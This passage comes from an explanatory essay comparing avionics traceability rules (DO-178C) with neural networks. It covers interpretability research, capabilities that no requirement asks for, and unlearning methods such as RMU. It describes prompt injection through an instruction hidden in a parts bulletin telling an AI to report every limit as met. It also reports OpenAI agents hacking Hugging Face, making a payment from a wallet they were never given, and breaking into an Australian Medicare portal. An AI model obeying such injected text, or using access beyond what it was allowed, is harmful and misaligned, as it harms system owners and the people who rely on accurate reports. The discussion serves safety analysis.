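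Aravantinos and Diehl considered only supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for each example, and a dataset that does not change. Nearly all of a general-purpose model's training takes place before engineers adapt it to a final task. Aravantinos and Diehl listed as an open question how to handle such early training on separate data, since it is "not connected to the final task".

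### Interpretability as a source of traces

Aravantinos and Diehl expected that progress in explaining networks might make new kinds of trace possible. The relevant field is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its results. Its basic experiment is ablation, in which researchers switch off part of a network, or freeze it at its average value, and measure what changes. If performance drops on only one task, they have evidence of a link between the part and that task, similar to the link a trace records.

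For years the main obstacle was deciding which parts of a network to trace. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If so, a single neuron is a poor unit to trace. Researchers have recently tried to get around this by training networks that are easier to interpret, dividing up the weights mathematically, and studying neurons again with better tools.

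Most of their results use the model's loss, which here measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so a lower loss is better.

#### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

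The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks for them. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss. Removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the network alone badly hurt performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

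The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is active on both kinds of opening mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. It uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark.

A reviewer could follow this almost as easily as code. A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes in long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is the same sort of defect as the ground speed that wraps round at 256 knots.

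We can learn less from the circuits about what else their parts do. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues take the low total of 41 as a hopeful sign that people could understand the parts completely. Someone applying DO-178C would want to know about the other 32. The researchers also found that some of the parts they checked had more than one meaning across the full range of training text.

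The approach also takes a lot of labor and computation. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still a problem. The researchers have also tried training a sparse model as a readable stand-in for an existing dense one, but the results are preliminary.

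Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from single weights and asking when each one matters. This is closer to a reviewer pointing at a line of code and asking why it is there.

The software sets a weight to zero and records where in a text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is `import` or `from`". To test the rule, the software restores the weight only where the rule applies, which should repair nearly all the damage to the predictions, and then only where it does not apply, which should repair almost none.

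In an invented example, removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only at `import` and `from` lowers the loss to 2.001, which undoes 90% of the increase. Restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss to 2.009, which undoes 10%. The score is the smaller of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, so here it is 90%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text, because without that limit the rule "always" would score 100%.

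The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights whose rules passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules passed reliably on average over ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
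| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the dense models, most of the apparent successes were due to chance in the text sample, so single weights look like a poor unit for tracing ordinary models. Even in the sparse models, about 85% or more of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so some of these weights may have a good explanation that the rules cannot express. They also stress that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes.

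#### Dividing the weights into components

The tiny network suggests another approach. Its single neuron with the weights (2, 1, 1, 3) combines the door warning and the workshop switch, and neuron coverage could not separate them. Simple subtraction can:

(2, 1, 1, 3) = (2, 1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 3)

Parameter decomposition looks for divisions like this in a real network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, write each weight matrix W, the table of weights between two sets of activations, approximately as a sum of simple pieces:

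W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece adds a pattern, u, to the output in proportion to how strongly the input matches another pattern, v. A matrix can be divided like this in infinitely many ways. The method searches for a division in which the model needs as few pieces as possible for any given token.

A second network gives each piece an importance, g, between 0 and 1 for each token. The software multiplies each piece by a factor between g and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be reduced by any amount or removed. It then compares the model's output with the original. The software chooses some of the factors at random and others by searching for the combination that changes the output most.

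Testing combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other. If one raises the output and another lowers it by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, and a simple ablation would wrongly suggest that neither does anything. An avionics developer could make a similar mistake by deleting two routines together, seeing no change in the output, and concluding that both were dead code.

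Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed for each token. Many of the pieces responded to recognisable kinds of text. The researchers used what they learned to manually edit the part of the model that predicts emotions. They did not decompose the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, which hold more than half of the parameters.

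The pieces reproduce the model only approximately. With all of them, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the pieces that had an importance above zero, it was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So the pieces rated as important leave out a good part of what the model learned after that point.

The search for damaging combinations gave a worse result. After 20 steps, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions (zero if they are identical) was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the altered predictions bore little resemblance to the originals. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches might not be desirable. But the search could weaken only what the method had rated as partly or wholly unnecessary, so a developer could not safely use those ratings as a list of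 parts that do nothing for a given input.

#### Reading neurons directly

Several groups have recently argued that the field gave up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from neurons can be as compact as those built with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to separate activations into distinct features. Neurons would be much more convenient for tracing because they are part of the delivered model, while a sparse autoencoder only approximates it.

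The boldest claim comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that Goodfire published in October 2026. It reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. A neuron in such a model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two directions, or poles, separately. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

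Cammarata warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. Many neurons also develop offshoots from their original job. One began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An interpretability researcher can reasonably count this as one job because its history makes sense. Under DO-178C, an offshoot that does not trace to a requirement would still be surplus.

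Cammarata's colleagues tested neurons more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model divided into blocks called experts, only a few of which process each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron they studied. Using a neuron's description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When that model simulated the neuron's strong activations, it repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could have.

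*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed matters more to someone checking traces, and it rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

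*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines what a neuron contributes once it is active, whereas most earlier labels described what activates it. A neuron adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers use. Shone and Dunlap worked out which concepts that pattern represents. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

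That is encouraging, but a single neuron can still serve more than one purpose. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active did not mention John. A developer who switched it off to remove knowledge of hacking tools would also interfere with answers about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts.

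Avionics software also has shared parts. A single routine for multiplying numbers may trace to dozens of requirements. This is accepted because the developer can search the program for every place that calls the routine. No one has an equally complete list of uses for the "John" neuron.

### What a label leaves open

To satisfy DO-178C, a developer would have to show that a part of the network serves a requirement and that it does nothing beyond what the requirements call for. The interpretability results are much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

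One reason is that researchers test labels on samples of text. A weight might matter after `import` and also when a particular string of twelve characters appears. If the string is not in the sample, the label "after `import`" will get a perfect score. More text of the same kind would probably not contain the string either. Knight Capital's old Power Peg routine would also have looked harmless in a sample of orders without the reused flag.

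Tigges and colleagues describe a milder real example, a neuron for Colorado that has a rare "tornado" mode. Their agents can also write text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which is a better way to look for unexpected behavior than sampling more text. But if the search finds nothing, the neuron may still have unexpected behavior that the search missed.

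The tests also rely on averages. Under the 75% threshold, up to a quarter of a weight's effect can fall outside its rule. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off account for little of the average loss, but a model might need some of them for a rarely used ability, which is the kind an avionics reviewer would be looking for.

Two parts of a network can also do something together that neither does alone. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it was applied. In some pairs, each vector steered towards one task, but the two added together steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that a correct label for a pattern at one strength can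 be wrong at another, and that correct labels for two patterns may not predict what they will do in combination. They do not show how often a model's own parts behave this way, because Hewitt built the vectors on purpose.

Lines of code can also interact in surprising ways, so developers at levels A to C have to test the links between components. They have a big advantage, because the programming language defines what each line does and the program names the variables it touches. The arithmetic of a weight is equally well defined, but its effect on the output depends on an enormous number of other weights.

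It is therefore hard to say what share of a model researchers have explained. The 90% in Cammarata's audit is a share of neuron poles with one main job, the 73% is a share of repaired damage, and the 15% is a share of nonzero weights in a small model built to be readable. None is a share of the model's functions. The strictest test, which required a reliable rule for each weight, gave less than 2% in both dense models. The neuron studies are much more favourable, but they mostly cover one type of layer and leave out the attention heads.

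Partial traces can still help find unwanted functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of models given extra training with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden. This is easier than accounting for a whole model from scratch, because the auditor had an earlier version to compare with.

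A complete account of a network's weights may not arrive soon. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on decomposing models fully into understandable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding its causes. For now, a developer who wants to know what a model can do beyond its requirements mostly has to test its behaviour.

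## Capabilities that no requirement asks for

Suppose an airline gives its technicians an assistant that uses the maintenance manuals to answer questions. A technician asks what torque to use for the nosewheel axle nut, and the assistant replies with the value and the number of the paragraph it came from. The supplier built the assistant on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available. With the right prompt, the same model can also write exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software), give advice on chemistry, and write persuasive messages.

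DO-178C would not normally apply to this assistant, because it runs on a tablet in a hangar. But a wrong torque value can end up on an aircraft, so it is reasonable to ask what the avionics approach would demand. Assume that the supplier has to meet the standard at level C, the lowest level at which developers must account for untraceable code. The main requirement might be:

- M-12: given a question about a maintenance task, the assistant shall reply with the steps and limits in the current manual and the number of the paragraph that contains them. If the manual does not answer the question, the assistant shall reply "not found".

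### Function, behaviour and capability

A component's function is the job designers assign to it. Vidot and colleagues describe how aircraft designers work down through three levels: the functions of the aircraft, the systems that perform them, and the individual items of software and hardware. An item gets its function from the levels above. The assistant's function is to answer questions from the manual, and would be even if it answered them badly.

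Behaviour is what the component does with a particular input. If a technician asks about the axle nut and the assistant replies "95 newton metres", a tester can record that reply and compare it with M-12.

A capability is something a person could get the component to do, given a suitable input, tools or further training. The model is capable of writing exploits even if no technician ever asks for one, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Testers have to infer a capability from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly.

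In conventional software, a reviewer can often see a capability without running the program. The door-warning program can flash its light only if someone wrote code to flash it. With a neural network, the only good evidence of a capability is usually the network's behaviour.

The FAA uses some of these words differently. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it has told industry that the "behavior" of a trained model means its output. That behaviour is intended if the input is inside the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the component is supposed to work, and unintended if the input is outside it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) illustrates such a domain with an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of speed, altitude and other conditions in which the aircraft can safely fly.

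This works well for the Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude. Engineers can define its domain as ranges of numbers, and a few lines of code can check whether an input falls inside them.

The FAA's definition gives odder results for the maintenance assistant, because it classifies behaviour by the input, regardless of what the model does with it. A question about making soap is presumably outside the domain, so a correct recipe and a polite refusal would both be unintended behaviour, while a wrong torque value in reply to an ordinary question would be intended. The FAA deals with wrong answers separately, by asking for measures of precision and expected error. But if a technician asks an ordinary question and the assistant breaks into the manufacturer's server to look for a newer manual, that is also intended behaviour under a literal reading. The FAA surely did not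 mean this, and it seems to have had much simpler models in mind, but its definition is still a poor guide to unallocated capabilities.

### The nearest DO-178C category

This assistant's ability to write exploits is unlike dead code because a technician could use it by typing a request. It is also unlike deactivated code because nobody wrote a requirement for it or built a mechanism to keep it switched off.

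The model's developer did want it to write programs, and sells it partly for that purpose, but it wanted this for a different product. Similarly, the alignment function on Ariane 5 ran in flight for a good reason that applied only to Ariane 4. DO-178C requires links to the requirements of the system at hand, and M-12 does not require the model to write programs.

The closest category is therefore extraneous code that can run, like the door counter. Knight Capital's Power Peg routine is a better comparison, because it did nothing for years before something triggered it. The fit is still imperfect, because nobody can identify which of a model's weights give it the ability to write exploits.

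It is also unclear who should deal with the problem. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025), an FAA presentation, divides responsibility for neural networks trained on labelled examples. The model's developers are responsible for its functionality and behaviour, the implementers for the final software, and the applicant for the safety of the aircraft. If the implementer buys a frontier model, its developers have probably never seen M-12, and the supplier who wrote M-12 does not know everything the model learned in training. Comparing capabilities with requirements takes both kinds of knowledge, which here belong to different companies.

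### The strict argument

Someone who wanted to apply the avionics rule directly could argue as follows:

1. Every part of an implementation must trace to a requirement, or the developer must remove it or lock it.
2. The model has capabilities that no requirement allocated to it calls for.
3. Those capabilities are parts of the implementation.
4. Therefore, the developer must remove or lock them.

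The rule about parts is roughly what DO-178C requires. Zietsman (2026) stresses in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it is a certification finding even if it works correctly. So the supplier could not defend the extra capabilities by pointing out that the model writes excellent programs.

Strictly, though, a developer can lock only code that traces to a requirement. The rule also applies only down to level C, which has already mattered in practice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins and the FAA agreed on a way to certify the altitude network at level D. They chose a low-criticality function so that they could work out what evidence is needed to certify a neural network with little risk to flights.

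#### A requirement broad enough to cover everything

The supplier could try to account for the surplus capabilities by adding a requirement such as "the assistant shall understand any question". Almost anything the model learned might help with some question, so almost every capability would trace to that requirement.

DO-178C does not accept requirements like this, because requirements have to be verifiable. If a tester tries 10,000 questions and the assistant understands them all, it might still not understand the next one. Zietsman also lists being unambiguous and free of unintended functionality among the criteria.

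Ordinary requirements also cover more cases than anyone can test. The door warning, for example, has to work at every speed above 40 knots. A tester can check it with a few speeds on each side of the limit, because the program makes a single comparison with 40 and so treats 41 and 90 knots the same way. There is no similar reason to expect a language model to treat two questions the same way when they look alike to a person.

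A narrower requirement would be verifiable:

- M-13: the assistant shall correctly interpret at least 98% of a fixed set of 2,000 recorded questions, including questions with misspellings, workshop abbreviations and missing words.

M-13 justifies much of the model's general knowledge of English, but not its ability to write exploits. A requirement such as "The assistant shall answer any question" would cover that ability, but it would also make writing exploits a required function. The supplier would then have to test whether the assistant writes them properly, and the safety assessors would have to consider what happens when it does.

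Another option is a derived requirement. Vidot and colleagues note that an item's requirements can come from the system above it and also from the item's own behaviour, which they call "emerging functions". The supplier might write that the model shall keep the general knowledge it acquired in training, which it needs to interpret questions. This is a good reason, but the requirement goes to the people responsible for system safety, who should ask what other capabilities come with that knowledge. To answer them, the supplier would need a list of the model's capabilities.

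In many AI products, the nearest thing to M-12 is the system prompt, the instructions that the supplier puts before every question. Zietsman accepts that nobody can trace a model's behaviour the way DO-178C requires for code, and proposes holding documents like the system prompt to similar criteria, including a clear statement of what is out of scope. This statement would make it easier to tell which capabilities are unallocated, but the model would still have them.

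The model has capabilities nobody asked for, but they do not divide neatly into required and surplus subjects. Suppose a technician asks whether MEK is an approved cleaner for a panel, and the manual lists "butanone", which is another name for the same solvent. The assistant needs a little chemistry to give the answer M-12 requires. It may also need to be somewhat persuasive when it explains to a technician in a hurry why the manual forbids skipping a check. Some chemistry and some persuasion are therefore part of the job, though the ability to write exploits is much harder to justify.

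#### Parts and dispositions

The claim that these capabilities are parts of the implementation is the weakest step. Consider a program with one line:

```
total := a + b;
```

This program can add 7 and 5. If the requirements happened not to call for that sum, a developer could not find the code for it and delete it, because the same line does all the other sums. To take the ability away, the developer would have to add something:

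```
if a = 7 and b = 5 then
   total := 0;
end if;
```

The program is now longer and can do less. Its ability to add 7 and 5 was a fact about what it would do if given those numbers, not a separate part of the program.

Cofer draws a similar contrast in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*. In current airborne software, engineers associate unintended behaviour with something identifiable, such as specific lines of code. In machine learning, such behaviour may emerge from the training data, and an unfamiliar input may activate the network in a new way and produce a dangerous output.

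A neural network probably has capabilities of both kinds. The ability to recite a particular recipe might depend on a few weights that do little else. Exploit-writing seems closer to the sum, because it draws on reading code, knowing how computers work, planning, and trying again after a failure, all of which a model uses for many ordinary tasks. Engineers have to find out by experiment how far they can separate a capability from the rest of a model, and the answer may differ between capabilities.

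The strict argument therefore fails because it depends on two meanings of "part". If "part" means the weights, the weights behind exploit-writing may also help the assistant answer questions about manuals, and DO-178C does not treat a routine as extraneous just because somebody could use it for something else. If "part" means a capability, the DO-178C rule does not directly apply, because it covers code and data.

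This reply is rather technical, however. Section 6.1.d of DO-178C calls for confidence in the absence of unintended functionality, which is about what the software does. A critic could drop the word "part" and argue that the supplier cannot have this confidence, because the assistant can write exploits and nobody intended it to. The critic would then not be claiming that the supplier must delete anything, since other evidence might provide the confidence, and this version of the argument is harder to answer. One way to test it is to look at components that aviation accepts even though they can do almost anything.

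### Processors and interpreters

The microprocessor in a flight computer can run any program that fits in its memory, including a chess program or an exploit. No aircraft requirement calls for chess, but regulators do not ask manufacturers to remove the processor's ability to play it.

An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, is just as flexible. If its language has variables, conditions and loops, it can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. Developers can use one in safety-related software, but they have to treat the scripts it runs as software too, with their own requirements and tests.

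Airliners are allowed to have computers even though any computer could do something unwanted. Generality alone is therefore not a defect, and someone defending the maintenance assistant can fairly ask why a language model should be treated differently.

One reason is that a processor, unlike a language model, has a manual that lists its instructions, perhaps a few hundred, and defines what each one does. "Execute each instruction as documented" is therefore a verifiable requirement, although verifying it for a modern processor is a lot of work. The processor's ability to play chess follows from those instructions, just as its ability to add 7 and 5 follows from the add instruction.

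A more important difference is where the knowledge is. A processor can play chess only if somebody supplies a chess program, which may run to thousands of lines and contains the knowledge of how to play. A model may be able to write an exploit from one sentence describing the target. If one sentence is enough, most of the capability came with the product, whereas a model that needed the whole exploit in the prompt would be about as dangerous as a text editor. The model is therefore more like a processor whose maker has already loaded it with a huge library of programs, without an index.

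#### Text that acts as a program

Aviation also controls what software aircraft processors run. The manufacturer verifies the program, and procedures ensure that each aircraft gets the right version. The sensors supply only data, and unless the software is badly flawed, a reading such as a ground speed of 90 knots cannot become a new instruction.

Language models do not have this separation. The assistant receives the supplier's instructions, the technician's question and the relevant manual pages as one sequence of tokens. If a parts maker's bulletin contains an instruction for AI systems to report every limit as met, the technician may never notice it, but the assistant might obey it. This is called prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, often successfully, but this learned tendency can fail.

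Conventional software has a related problem. An attacker can sometimes type a database command into a box meant for a name and get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending commands and data separately. That technique does not work well for a model designed to read text and act on its meaning.

The comparison fails for at least some products that read untrusted text. Regulators would hardly accept an interpreter in an aircraft if it ran scripts from strangers. They can accept general-purpose components because somebody controls the programs. A version of the assistant that offered technicians a fixed menu of questions and read only approved manuals would come fairly close to that level of control, since the supplier could test every prompt in advance, but a version that accepted free text and read suppliers' emails would be far from it.

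Aviation's planned standard for machine learning was not going to settle how to treat capabilities not covered by any requirement. Jahn (2025) described the draft, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, at an FAA meeting with industry. The first issue was to exclude information security and cover only models up to level C that are trained by supervised learning and do not change in service.

### Why nobody can list all the capabilities

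Elicitation, the effort to find out what a model can do, cannot give the supplier a full list of unallocated capabilities, so the safety assessors cannot even review them all one by one.

The number of possible inputs is one obstacle. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

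There is also no natural way to count capabilities. "Write exploits" could be one entry, or each kind of flaw and each kind of system could have its own. Nobody can say how many entries a complete list would have, so a developer can't finish tracing capabilities the way they can finish tracing a program, which has a definite number of lines.

The capabilities a tester finds also depend on how hard the tester tries. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems. One model's score on a standard set of problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Its weights had not changed, so a test without those words would have badly underestimated the model. Access to tools or further training can make a similar difference. The list of a model's known capabilities can therefore grow even after a supplier freezes the weights on delivery,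 because somebody may later discover a better prompt.

More recent evidence concerns how much computation a model gets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's finding that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible, along with a lot of time and reasoning tokens (the text a model produces while working towards an answer). Some of the token budgets were far larger than normal. The finding describes what the agents did and does not directly measure what they were able to do, but a tester who used short, solvable tasks would probably have seen much less of this conduct.

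Testing can also miss a capability by chance. Zietsman points out that a model can give different outputs for the same input, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. If a model produces a working exploit in one attempt out of 1,000 on average, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no success.

A test can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because another attempt might succeed. Any list of a model's capabilities is therefore a minimum. Developers can still learn a lot by testing hard for a few dangerous skills, and this may be more useful for safety than a long list of harmless abilities. But they can test only for skills they have thought of, whereas an avionics reviewer who works through the code line by line can find a surplus function that nobody had thought of.

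Developers can even be slow to notice what their models have already done. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents taking unauthorised actions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent made a payment in June using a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

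### The Australian Medicare portal

Another of OpenAI's agents caused a political row in Australia. In June 2026, the company asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

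OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, describing how the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks after the email and said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

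Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived versions of the site directed visitors to an address that needed no login, so the agent may have followed the site's own code. This is compatible with OpenAI's description, since the agent could have got in through an unprotected address. The dispute is mainly about how badly the government had protected the site. Research into medical spending did not require the agent to create files on a government server, and OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

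The case shows that an agent can use an unallocated capability without a hostile prompt or an unusual question, though it does not show how often a product with normal safeguards would break in like this. A request to research medical spending would fall well inside the operational design domain of any research agent, so the break-in would count as intended behaviour under a literal reading of the FAA's definition.

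The case also shows why such a capability is hard to treat as a separate part. A research agent has to explore websites, write small programs to collect data, and try another route when the first one fails. The agent in this case probably used much the same skills to get into the portal.

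## Removing a capability by unlearning

The supplier of the maintenance assistant might decide that its model should not be able to write exploits at all. There are no lines of code to delete, but the supplier can try to remove the ability through further training, which researchers call unlearning.

Researchers first studied unlearning as a way to protect privacy. European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies delete their personal data, and researchers wanted to remove one person's data from a model without retraining the whole model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) says the aim later widened from removing the effect of particular training data to suppressing a type of output. The paper argues that these are fundamentally different goals and that treating them as interchangeable causes confusion. DO-178C makes a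 similar distinction between deleted code and code that is present but switched off.

An engineer usually starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the unwanted knowledge or skill, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should still be able to do. Neither set specifies which weights to change, so that is determined during training.

### Gradient ascent

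Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the model's loss. Gradient ascent changes them to raise the loss on the forget set.

Suppose the forget set contains "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the last word. The loss for that word is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If training pushes the probability down to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, so the training has no natural stopping point and keeps disturbing weights that the model needs for other things. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists "catastrophic collapse" as a limitation of this method.

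The usual remedy is gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set. The training software minimizes

L = −L_forget + α·L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the average losses on the two sets, and α is a number that sets how much the retain set counts.

### WMDP and representation misdirection

Much of the research on unlearning dangerous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A public list of truly dangerous facts would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about neighbouring topics and components instead. They also held back 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. A model scored similarly on those and the public ones, both before and after unlearning,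 which suggests that the proxy is reasonable.

The same paper introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the activations inside the model rather than on its output, as gradient ascent does. The engineer chooses a layer and a random pattern of activations. On text from the forget set, training pushes that layer's activations towards the random pattern, so later layers receive something close to nonsense. Training also keeps the layer's activations close to their original values on text from the retain set.

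```
L_forget = average over forget texts of (1/n) Σ ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²
L_retain = average over retain texts of (1/n) Σ ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²
L        = L_forget + α·L_retain
```

- t is a token, n is the number of tokens in the text, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- M_new(t) is the list of activations at the chosen layer in the model under training. M_old(t) is the same list in an untouched copy.
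- u is a random list of numbers, scaled to length 1, that stays the same throughout training.
- c sets how large the random activations should be.
- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists.
- α again sets how much the retain set counts.

If there were only two activations, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target would be (6, 8). If a token in the forget set currently produces (1, 2), the squared distance is 5² + 6² = 61, and training changes the weights to reduce it.

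The table shows the percentage of questions that three open models answered correctly before and after RMU. MMLU is a broad set of exam questions that measures how much general knowledge the models kept. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
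| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The biosecurity results are impressive. The cybersecurity results are less so, because the models had little cybersecurity knowledge to begin with. Multiple-choice questions are also a narrow test of capability, since a model that fails questions about exploits might still be able to write an exploit. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly tested capability removal with multiple-choice questions and have seldom used open questions.

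Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was hard to reach. Simple classifiers could not read the answers from the activations, and an automated search for a prompt that would extract them failed, although it worked quickly on the original model. But RMU changed only three layers, and they conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Any information about viruses in the later layers is presumably still in their weights. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a significant part of RMU's effect comes from noise that the model adds when it detects a hazardous subject. If so, RMU is rather like the program that returned zero for 7 plus 5, where a check for the forbidden case was added without removing anything.

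A low test score is weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge being tested. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting the model's activations while it ran. The method did not change any weights, so the model still contained everything it had learned.

### Testing whether the knowledge has gone

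Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, and in which a developer trains the same model and then makes it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the date completely, nobody can tell from the weights which world the model came from. In symbols,

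I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing gives no clue about another.

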